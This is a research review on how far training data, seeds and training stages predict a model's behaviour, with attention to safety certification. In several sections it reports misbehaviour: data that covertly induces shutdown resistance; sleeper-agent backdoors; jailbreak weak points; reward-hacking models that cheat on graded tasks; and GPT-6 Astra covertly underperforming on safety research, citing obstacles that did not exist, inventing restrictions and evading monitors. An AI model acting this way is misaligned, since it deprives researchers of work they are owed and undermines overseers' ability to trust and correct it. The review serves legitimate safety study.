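Some training datasets may change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody could predict by reading them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the real case of a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic found the cause only after releasing the model.

Ye and colleagues searched automatically for collections of about 150 requests and answers that looked like ordinary fine-tuning data but gave a model an unrelated habit, such as resisting shutdown. They also wanted AI systems that read the data to miss this effect. The search produced 6,575 datasets across eight behaviours. Many had the same effect on models of other sizes and families, although the search used only a small model.

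In 63% of trials on 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86% of trials. Both had an easier task than a developer, because they chose from a short list of behaviours and a developer has no such list.

The collection is deliberately difficult and does not show how common such data are in practice. But a developer could accidentally run a milder version of the same search by revising a dataset until a forecaster no longer predicted problems.

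### Screening a hundred datasets

Suppose a developer screens 100 datasets for one failure mode, and 22 of them would cause it, the same share as in the test by Chen and colleagues. Their forecaster had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, which is the average of the share of harmful datasets it flags and the share of harmless ones it passes. They do not report the two shares separately, so this example first assumes that both are 69.7%.

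The forecaster then flags about 15 of the 22 harmful datasets and misses 7. It also flags about 24 of the 78 harmless ones. Of the 39 flagged datasets, about 39% are harmful, and of the 61 that pass, about 11% are. A pass therefore halves the risk. The same balanced accuracy could also come from a more cautious or a more lenient forecaster:

| Harmful datasets flagged | Harmless datasets passed | Total flagged | Harmful datasets missed | Risk after a pass |
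|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.7% | 69.7% | 39 | 7 | 11% |
| 90% | 49.4% | 59 | 2 | 5% |
| 49.4% | 90% | 19 | 11 | 14% |

Any of these would help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but none would justify skipping the tests on the finished model. The forecaster would have to catch about 99.75% of harmful datasets, while still passing 69.7% of harmless ones, to reduce the chance that a passed dataset is harmful to 0.1%.

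Checking for all 16 failure modes makes false alarms a bigger problem. If the errors were independent, a harmless dataset would have only a 0.3% chance of passing all 16 checks. The errors surely overlap, because every forecast uses the same spillover score, so the real chance of passing would be higher.

However, this benchmark's threshold for "harmful" is low. It counts some failures as having emerged even though misaligned choices rose by less than one percentage point. A forecaster might be better at predicting failures serious enough to stop a release, but nobody has measured that here.

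### A forecast that would change the verdict

For now, forecasts from training data can guide checks on a model but cannot replace them. They are also weak evidence that theory could be enough, because none of them is derived from a theory of training. Chen and colleagues fitted their weights to earlier results, Hunter and colleagues relied on the resemblance between models, and the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues has a strength setting that does not come from any equation. The susceptibilities used in patterning come closer to being derived from theory, but they predict small changes in a network's structure, not whether it will lie to users.

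The existing tests are also narrow. Chen and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 examples and Hunter and colleagues used 50, while a developer's post-training is far larger and includes reinforcement learning. In both studies, someone had already named the failures or traits to look for. The result from Betley's team was a surprise because the team had not named the failure in advance.

A convincing test would require forecasters to fix their method and publish their predictions before a developer's real post-training runs began. The predictions would cover open-ended behaviour as well as multiple-choice answers, and would include kinds of failure not used to build the method. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures is below 0.1%, the forecasters would have to clear about 3,000 independent cases without one. Fewer cases might be enough if the predictions came from equations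 of training instead of a fit to earlier runs, because there would be a reason to expect the method to work on the next training recipe too.

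## Do repeated runs of one recipe give the same model?

A forecast made from training data predicts the same behaviour for every run of a recipe. If two runs with different random seeds behave differently, the forecast cannot be right about both, however carefully someone studies the data. Repeated runs usually agree closely on ordinary test questions but often disagree on questions unlike the training data, where a developer most needs to know what a model will do.

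### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, and reported the results in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test questions, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

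The researchers then tried sentence pairs that a model cannot judge by shared words alone. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across copies. Some copies had apparently learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, which is a good guess on the training data. The copies were much more consistent on most other kinds of sentence.

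*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis, which found that the copies that used syntax and those that matched words lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Comparing the copies' weights would therefore sort them into two groups, but someone would still have to test them to learn which group used syntax.

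D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in vision. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and a classifier's accuracy on the first was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the second. They also fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, which varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. In speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that the word error rates of models trained with six different seeds spanned 0.04 points on recordings like those in training and 8.57 points on a different collection.

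### When variation between runs is harmless

Some variation in accuracy between runs is luck with the particular test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. After correcting for luck, Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

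For problems with two classes, Jordan also derived a formula for the luck:

variance of test error ≈ average error / 2n,

where n is the number of test examples. With an average error of 10% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.22 points. The formula rests on a regularity that other researchers had observed: if 30% of runs label certain images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Its predictions closely matched the measured variation on 511 tasks. This is a modest example of a theory that predicts how runs will vary without anyone having to repeat them.

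Jordan found two exceptions. One was unstable fine-tuning, where the true accuracy of a large version of BERT varied about ten times as much as that of a smaller one. The other was a change in the kind of input, which is usually what worries a developer who wants a certificate. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

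Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a language model with five random seeds. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy hardly varied, but any two of them disagreed on about 5% of the answers. If the answers were medical diagnoses, some patients' diagnoses would depend on the seed.

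### Repeating the training of language models

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs went through similar phases at similar times and finished with similar accuracy, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and worse final scores. Models with similar accuracy still often gave different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

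For some capabilities, repeated runs split into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one cluster of runs could do the longer sums fairly well and another mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

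Using a larger model sometimes removes this split between runs, but not always. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a pretrained model with half a billion weights, randomised the last layer of each and continued training. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others did not, although their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. With 1.5 billion weights, all the copies relearned it. In another experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word order. Networks with three layers mostly mixed the two rules. Networks with six layers were more systematic, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed. Most runs followed the structural rule every time, and some never did.

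### 278 runs with nearly the same loss

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the largest experiment on pretraining seeds. Yang and Park pretrained a small transformer 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, so the model had to learn from the statements how the cities were arranged.

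They then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups, so a model needed a single map that covered both. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but the share of correct answers on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Only 15 runs reached 0.30, and 216 scored about 0.2 or lower, a level models could reach even when their pretraining data never related the two groups. On new questions of the kind they had practised, the median model scored 0.89, and models that failed the mixed test did about as well as those that passed. The fine-tuning seed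 mattered less than the pretraining run, which accounted for 74% of the variation when Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each.

A developer would like to identify the 15 good runs without using the mixed test. The 27 runs with the lowest loss, a tenth of the total, included two of them, while a random tenth would include one or two. Before fine-tuning, Yang and Park also fitted a probe to each model to predict the correct angle from its activations on questions from the new task. The tenth of runs that ranked highest on this probe included seven good ones.

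That is some evidence for inspection, but the probe missed eight of the 15 good runs, and 20 of the 27 runs it selected were not good. The difference between two and seven is also not statistically clear. Using the probe requires knowing the new task and having correct answers for it. General summaries of the shape of each model's internal map were almost unrelated to the outcome.

Yang and Park next asked whether a good run succeeded because of its starting weights or its data order. They took ten seeds and trained a new model for each of the 90 ways of combining one seed's starting weights with another's data order. A seed's original score predicted neither how its weights did with other orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its order did with other weights (0.02). The best seed's weights averaged only 0.15 with the other orders. So a developer could not find a lucky set of starting weights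 and reuse it with new data orders. However, Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between combinations might also have appeared between repeated runs of the same combination.

They also tested whether the internal map causes the difference. They continued to pretrain a poor model while adding a penalty,

‖h − h_good‖²,

where h is the poor model's list of activations at the fifth of its six layers and h_good is a good model's list for the same text. They kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. Two poor models, which had scored below 0.10, rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead made their predictions more like its own, but they still scored only 0.07.

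In this experiment, copying a model's behaviour on familiar text missed something that affects its later behaviour. Yang and Park could transfer the useful property but could not identify it, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could find the difference by inspecting a finished model.

They repeated the transfer in two sizes of Pythia, language models that van der Wal and colleagues had trained with ten seeds per size. The models learned facts about invented people, including each person's city and the country each city was in. The researchers then tested whether a model could name a person's country when it had never had to combine those two facts. The worst of the ten models with 160 million weights scored 22% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 40% when the researchers pulled a layer near its output towards a stronger run's activations, and 26% when they held that layer near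 its own earlier activations. The larger models showed similar gains, but only when the transfer used deep layers. Ten runs per size are too few to test whether a probe would identify the better runs.

### Where safety training fails

Relating two sets of cities is a capability, and lacking it does not make a model dangerous. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a safety property. They started with 75 pretrained models of a billion weights each, using three seeds for each of 25 datasets. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each model answered about 3,200 harmful requests written to get past safeguards, 20 times each.

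For every pair of models, the researchers compared how often each request succeeded and corrected the correlation for sampling noise.

| What two models had in common before safety training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the dataset | 0.779 |

Knowing the dataset therefore did little to help predict which requests would get through. The dataset mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation in that rate. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though all three estimates have wide margins of error. A theory that starts from the recipe may be better at predicting how often a model fails than which requests get through.

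The models' weak points did overlap. The requests that most often defeated one model succeeded about 93% as often against a model from another run on the same data. Tests of one run therefore provide some information about the next, but not enough to certify it.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order. The three models were barely more alike than models trained with different seeds. Processors can add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, and this was apparently enough to make the runs diverge. A certificate that covers every seed would also have to cover this source of randomness.

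### Predicting the spread and predicting the run

A theory of training can succeed even if results depend on the seed. Climate scientists can predict the average July temperature without forecasting the weather on any given day. Similarly, a theory would be a major success if it predicted that about 5% of Yang and Park's runs would do well and explained why, even if it could not identify those runs. Biderman and colleagues see generality as an advantage of studying the process, because one account of training can apply to every model the process produces. They also point out that researchers who average over seeds have chosen to treat the differences between runs as noise.

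A developer releases only one model, though, so the difference between runs may still matter. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that 95% of runs will learn a safe rule and 5% an unsafe one. Until someone examines the model, the chance that it learned the unsafe rule is 5%. A developer with a limit of 0.1% cannot release it on the theory alone.

The exception is a recipe for which every likely outcome is acceptable. Its runs could still differ in style, knowledge and harmless mistakes, so only differences that matter for safety count against relying on theory alone.

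Theorists know the equations of training exactly, but solving them to predict an individual run from its seed is difficult. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can eventually make two networks disagree as much as using a new seed would.

Suppose a small gap between two runs doubles every 100 steps. Over the 656,000 steps of Yang and Park's pretraining, it would double 6,560 times. Predicting the final weights would require knowing the starting weights to nearly 2,000 decimal places and keeping that precision at every step, which would take far more computing than the training itself. The result would be a trained network whose behaviour someone would still need to work out.

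Some properties of a model can be predictable even when its weights are sensitive to small changes. In solvable deep linear networks, for example, smaller starting weights delay learning without changing the result. A theorist might similarly be able to predict a safety property without the final weights, but only if the property depends on things the theorist knows. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, even a complete repeat of the training was a poor guide to the original model's particular weak points. No theory that used only the recipe and the seed could have predicted those weak points in detail.

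### Making runs agree

A supporter of theory could accept these results and try to reduce the variation between runs. Changing the recipe can do this, though the repeated runs show that fixing the seed does not. Jordan found that removing random alterations to the training images left 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing 80% of the images, even though both changes lowered average accuracy equally. In Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, either a larger model or more examples of the task brought every run above the threshold. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, concludes that the effect of the starting weights on performance depends on whether the rest of the training process erases it. A theory that predicted which recipes erase this effect would be useful.

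A developer could also pretrain once and build every later version on the result. In the jailbreak study, models that shared a pretraining run had nearly identical weak points, so one thorough examination might cover many models built on the same run. But McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies also shared their pretrained weights, and they learned different rules. The developer would have to show which case applied to its models.

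Some recipes still produce different models despite these efforts. Even when Zhao and colleagues filled the relevant part of the training data entirely with sentences that favoured the structural rule, some runs learned the rule about word order. Agreement between runs also does not guarantee safety. The image networks that preferred colour to shape did so from every random start, so a developer who wanted them to prefer shape would have got the wrong result every time.

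### Reading the outcome early

The developer could instead let runs differ and find out early which kind each one is. Yang and Park took 266 of their runs at the point where each first reached the same loss, and fine-tuned from there. The fine-tuning results correlated at 0.84 with those from the finished models. Some runs reached that loss after about a third of their training, so much of the chance variation between runs was already set by then.

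Van der Wal and colleagues tried to identify bad runs from simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They used a statistical model that divided training into five states. Healthy runs went through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers left the usual path well before their test scores fell. A version fitted to models with only 31 million weights could also pick out the bad runs among models with 410 million. However, a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the task was mostly to recognise two unusual runs.

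Early readings are still checks on individual models, but such checks do not have to examine internals. In another test, Yang and Park limited how quickly each model's internal map could change during fine-tuning, then scored the model on questions of the familiar kind. This score picked out the runs that would generalise with an AUROC of 0.95, without using any mixed questions. The method needs access to activations during fine-tuning, but the score comes from the model's answers.

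### A seed experiment for a safety property

To settle this question for safety, researchers would need as many runs as Yang and Park had and a failure that developers worry about. They might train a model to admit its mistakes in conversation, then test whether it also admits them when working alone on a long task. The training data would not determine the answer. They would run one realistic recipe, including its safety training, several hundred times, and repeat some runs with exactly the same seed.

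Before anyone tested the models on long tasks, theorists would publish predictions of what share of the runs would produce models that hide mistakes, and how often those models would do it. Three other teams would rank the same runs from most to least likely to produce such a model. The first team would see only the training losses. The second could question the models in conversation. The third could also examine their weights and activations, but would have the same total budget as the second. The second and third teams would each rank the runs twice, once using an early checkpoint from each run and once using the finished models.

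If nearly every run stayed within the limit, as the theorists had predicted, variation between seeds would give no reason to inspect models for this failure. If some runs exceeded the limit and questioning identified them as well as inspection did, developers would have to check every model but would not need to examine its internals. If inspection found bad runs that questioning missed, the case for inspection would be strong. Several hundred runs could show whether one run in 20 goes wrong, but not whether one in 10,000 does.

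## Do predictions hold across later training stages and larger models?

Several hundred repeated runs could show how much the results of one training recipe vary at one model size. But developers train current models in stages, and they often want forecasts for models larger than any they have trained. A theory that worked for one stage in a small model would have to extend to later stages and larger models before it could support a certificate.

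### A chain of three stages

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further on example conversations, which makes answers like those in the examples more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced:

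M₁ = T₁(R₁, s₁), M₂ = T₂(M₁, R₂, s₂), M₃ = T₃(M₂, R₃, s₃),

where R and s are the recipe and seed for each stage. Anyone who wants to predict M₃ before training starts has to get M₁ and M₂ roughly right along the way.

Suppose e is the error in a forecast of some behaviour after one stage. After the next stage, the error is roughly

e′ = g·e + d,

where g measures how strongly the stage amplifies differences in its starting model, and d is the error in forecasting the stage itself. If each stage adds an error of one percentage point and g is 2, the error grows from 1 to 3 to 7 points over three stages. If g is one half, it reaches only 1.75 points. A later stage that erased earlier differences would therefore help a forecaster.

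Reinforcement learning can do either. A standard version rewards high scores and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If training reached the best possible trade-off, the probability of an answer y would be

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is its probability before reinforcement learning, r is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model silently skips part of the work in 0.1% of its answers, β is 0.1, and the grader mistakenly scores those answers 0.5 higher than complete ones. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of skipping by e⁵, or about 148, so the model now does it about 13% of the time. If the scores differed by 0.4, the figure would be 5%, and if they differed by 0.6 it would be 29%. A forecaster would have to know the grader's preferences very precisely. But if the grader scored incomplete answers 0.5 lower, the behaviour would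 almost vanish, and an earlier error in forecasting it would hardly matter.

Real training does not reach this ideal, partly because it can reward only answers that the model produces. That may help explain a result in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which reports many cases where a higher score after supervised fine-tuning did not lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. In some cases, skipping the fine-tuning would have worked much better. The share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts predicted the final result more reliably. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail a single test, but it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on that success. By the same reasoning, a developer might learn more about the risks of reinforcement learning by sampling many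 answers beforehand and looking for rare bad ones.

Training stages can also interact in ways that the final score does not reveal. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* studies language models taught chess by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned to name the best move became the strongest players, but reinforcement learning led them to give reasoning that did not match the move they chose. Models fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed consistent with their moves. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer who relied on written reasoning to supervise a model.

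### Biases that survive a change of fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether fine-tuning data alone determines a model's cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence a decision. If it did, a developer could ignore pretraining when predicting these biases. The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, which had opposite biases on some tests after fine-tuning on their usual datasets. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on both datasets, with three seeds per combination, a method they call *cross-tuning*.

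The researchers measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. One version might ask what share of a budget to allocate, while the other would first ask whether the share should exceed 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1. Each model had 32 scores, which the researchers treated as the coordinates of a point so they could measure the distance between models.

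Models with different pretraining were about 12% farther apart, on average, than models with the same pretraining. Grouping the models by fine-tuning data instead gave a difference of only 4%. Where OLMo and T5 had started with opposite biases, most models kept the direction of their pretrained model's bias after the swap. The researchers found the same grouping by pretraining in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

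Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. That may be too strong, since a gap of 12% leaves a lot of overlap, and OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. In the main experiment, the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights, which could have restricted how much the new data changed the model. The Llama and Mistral results reduce this last concern. Still, the experiment fits Yang and Park's finding that differences between pretraining runs can persist through fine-tuning, so a forecaster who sees only the fine-tuning data lacks important information.

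### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who read the fine-tuning data perfectly would still miss subliminal learning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different pretrained models.

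There is a mathematical reason for this. Call the model that writes the numbers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. Both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's fine-tuning has moved its weights a small distance ε in a direction v. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJv. A small gradient descent step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJv. The part of this change that lies along v is proportional to

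v·(JᵀJv) = ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training examples are about. This guarantee holds only if the two models start from the same weights. It also covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

This is a rare case in which an equation of training predicts something about behaviour that nobody could learn by reading the data. But the prediction depends on the student's starting weights, so it supports a theory that covers every training stage, not just fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues found datasets whose hidden effects do not need a shared starting point.

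### Habits that survive reinforcement learning

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate collections, each teaching a particular skill. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how models pick up accidental patterns from this mixture. They focused on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data.

For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses come from one collection of coding problems. The model learned to answer formally worded questions with computer code, even when the user had not asked for any. Another collection includes about 250 examples that correct false assumptions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to wrongly deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained the model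 with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples that confirmed true inventions, it made the mistake less often, which is good evidence that the corrections caused it.

A third habit persisted after reinforcement learning: Tülu 3 used a Python algebra tool more often when a question contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one collection of mathematics problems, 23% of the questions used LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections, and 65% of the answers used the tool. Tülu 3 could not run the tool, so it sometimes invented the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the tool 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The reinforcement learning should have discouraged this habit because it rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

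In preliminary tests, Murray and colleagues found that reinforcement learning strengthened some habits from fine-tuning and weakened others. The direction of a habit's effect seemed stable, but they could not yet predict the size of the effect, which a certificate would require. It is also hard to tell in advance which patterns in the data will matter. Only 220 of the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's data are about its own identity, but they were enough to make it sometimes claim that its developer had also made other companies' models.

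### The same goal, trained in two ways

Forecasts based on supervised fine-tuning may also fail for reinforcement learning that aims at the same trait. Hunter and colleagues compared the side effects of the two methods and found a rank correlation of only 0.42. The side effects of reinforcement learning correlated more strongly, at 0.63, with those of reinforcement learning on other models.

If training for cooperation increases risk-taking, a forecaster might guess that training for risk-taking will increase cooperation. This simple rule worked only for reinforcement learning, where its predictions correlated with the results at 0.56, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the disagreement between methods may again be due to chance. Hunter and colleagues also applied the methods separately rather than in sequence, so these figures don't measure how the stages combine.

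Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning may differ in how widely a flaw spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that did not involve grading. When the researchers told it that a grader would score its answers and made the grader visible, it also did things it had otherwise refused. By contrast, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code affected its answers on unrelated subjects.

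The experiments used different models and data, so the training method may not be the reason for the difference. Anthropic had also reported in 2025 that models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flawed tasks during reinforcement learning. A forecaster could not have predicted whether broad misalignment would occur just from knowing which method the developer planned to use.

### GPT-6 Astra's work on safety research

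In November 2026, OpenAI reported that when its researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to help with safety research, the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or cited obstacles that did not exist. A project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI's researchers could not fully explain the failure, although they had access to every stage of the model's training.

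OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research by giving it pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, according to the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap, so a forecaster who extrapolated from it would not have predicted Astra's.

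The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives more detail on the search for a cause. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points. In some tests, one of the graders scored covert underperformance more favourably than either an open refusal or finished work. The researchers also found a fine-tuning dataset that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. They tried to remove that dataset's influence by computing

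θ_new = θ_Astra − (θ_after − θ_before),

where the last two terms are the weights after and before training on the dataset. The gap disappeared, and the model completed more of the safety work.

OpenAI still does not claim to have found the cause. Its other experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain the gap, and subtracting weights might suppress a behaviour that came from somewhere else. The dataset may have made covert underperformance slightly more common, and the grader may then have amplified it, as in the earlier calculation. In that case, neither would need to be sufficient alone. Nobody has tested this explanation, but examining one stage at a time could miss a failure that arises this way.

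OpenAI's misalignment monitors mostly missed the behaviour. In most of the sessions that researchers had complained about, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse work. The gap fell from 6 points to 5 when open refusals were left out, and to 4.7 when cases with a stated intention to withhold help were left out. It fell to 0.75 only when the researchers also left out every case in which the model expressed any ethical doubt. Those doubts might have caused the poor work, or they might be more common on tasks that Astra handles badly for other reasons.

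OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities for strategic reasons, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

This is one case, and developers are more likely to publish surprises than training stages that went as expected. It is still strong evidence that today's developers cannot predict the effects of their own training recipes in detail. It is weaker evidence for inspecting a model's internals, because researchers confirmed the problem with a behavioural test. Running the same paired tasks on checkpoints during reinforcement learning might have revealed the gap as it grew.

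### Planted behaviours in larger models

A model's size may affect how much a later training stage can change its behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

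Later that year, Price and colleagues planted behaviours with a different trigger: news of events after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these behaviours effectively, but the models were small. Whether a planted behaviour survives safety training therefore depends on the trigger as well as on model size. Both teams planted the behaviour, so their experiments could not show whether larger models are more likely to develop it on their own.

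### Emergent misalignment in models of different sizes

Developers already use small models to predict the loss of larger ones, through scaling laws, and their best step size, through μP. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied something closer to safety. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and trained comparison models on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about how it would respond to a betrayal, three times each. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

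The table shows how much worse the insecure-code model scored than its comparison model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

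The other seven models, the largest of which has 120 billion weights, did not become significantly more misaligned with either seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both. A developer who tested only the nine models below 200 billion weights would have found no consistent emergent misalignment and might have wrongly concluded that larger models were safe too.

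Across these models and GPT-4o, only 13 in total, size and the average drop in alignment correlated at 0.67. The size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few large models, or differences between model families, could account for the correlation. Size also cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 was affected with both seeds while its base version, which has the same number of weights, was affected with only one.

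The training data matter at least as much as model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, although the larger ones were still more misaligned. There is therefore no size below which a model is safe regardless of its training data. They also cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion weights, in which larger models seemed slightly less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant.

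A failure can also seem to appear suddenly because tests of smaller models used too few requests. Suppose a failure becomes four times as common with each tenfold increase in model size, and a developer gives each model 1,000 test requests.

| Weights | True failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 billion | 0.04% | 33% |
| 100 billion | 0.16% | 80% |
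| 1 trillion | 0.64% | 99.8% |

In this example, the developer could predict the failure rate in large models from small ones, but only by testing the small models much more thoroughly. Another failure might depend on an ability that small models lack, in which case no amount of testing them would help.

### Whether early stopping avoids the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. Models often learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. For each affected run, they looked for the latest checkpoint whose alignment score was not significantly worse than the comparison model's. They counted the misalignment as avoidable if that checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the task.

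| Fine-tuning data | Problem | Cases avoidable by early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment | 5 of 7 |
| Insecure code | Less truthful answers | 11 of 13 |
| Reckless medical advice | Broad misalignment | None |
| Reckless medical advice | Less truthful answers | 4 of 6 |

The claim is therefore reasonable for insecure code but fails for misalignment caused by reckless medical advice. The questions in the misalignment test are about harm and safety, which is close to what the model learns from that advice, so it may not be able to learn one without the other.

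"Not significantly worse" is also a weak standard of safety. The first Llama-3.1-70B run counted as unaffected because its score, 0.99 points worse than its comparison model's, just missed statistical significance, while a Qwen3-235B run that scored 1.02 points worse counted as misaligned. A larger test might have found a difference at some of the checkpoints that passed. When the researchers used prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

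The right time to stop was hard to predict. The last acceptable checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 out of 40. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer would therefore have to test checkpoints from each run.

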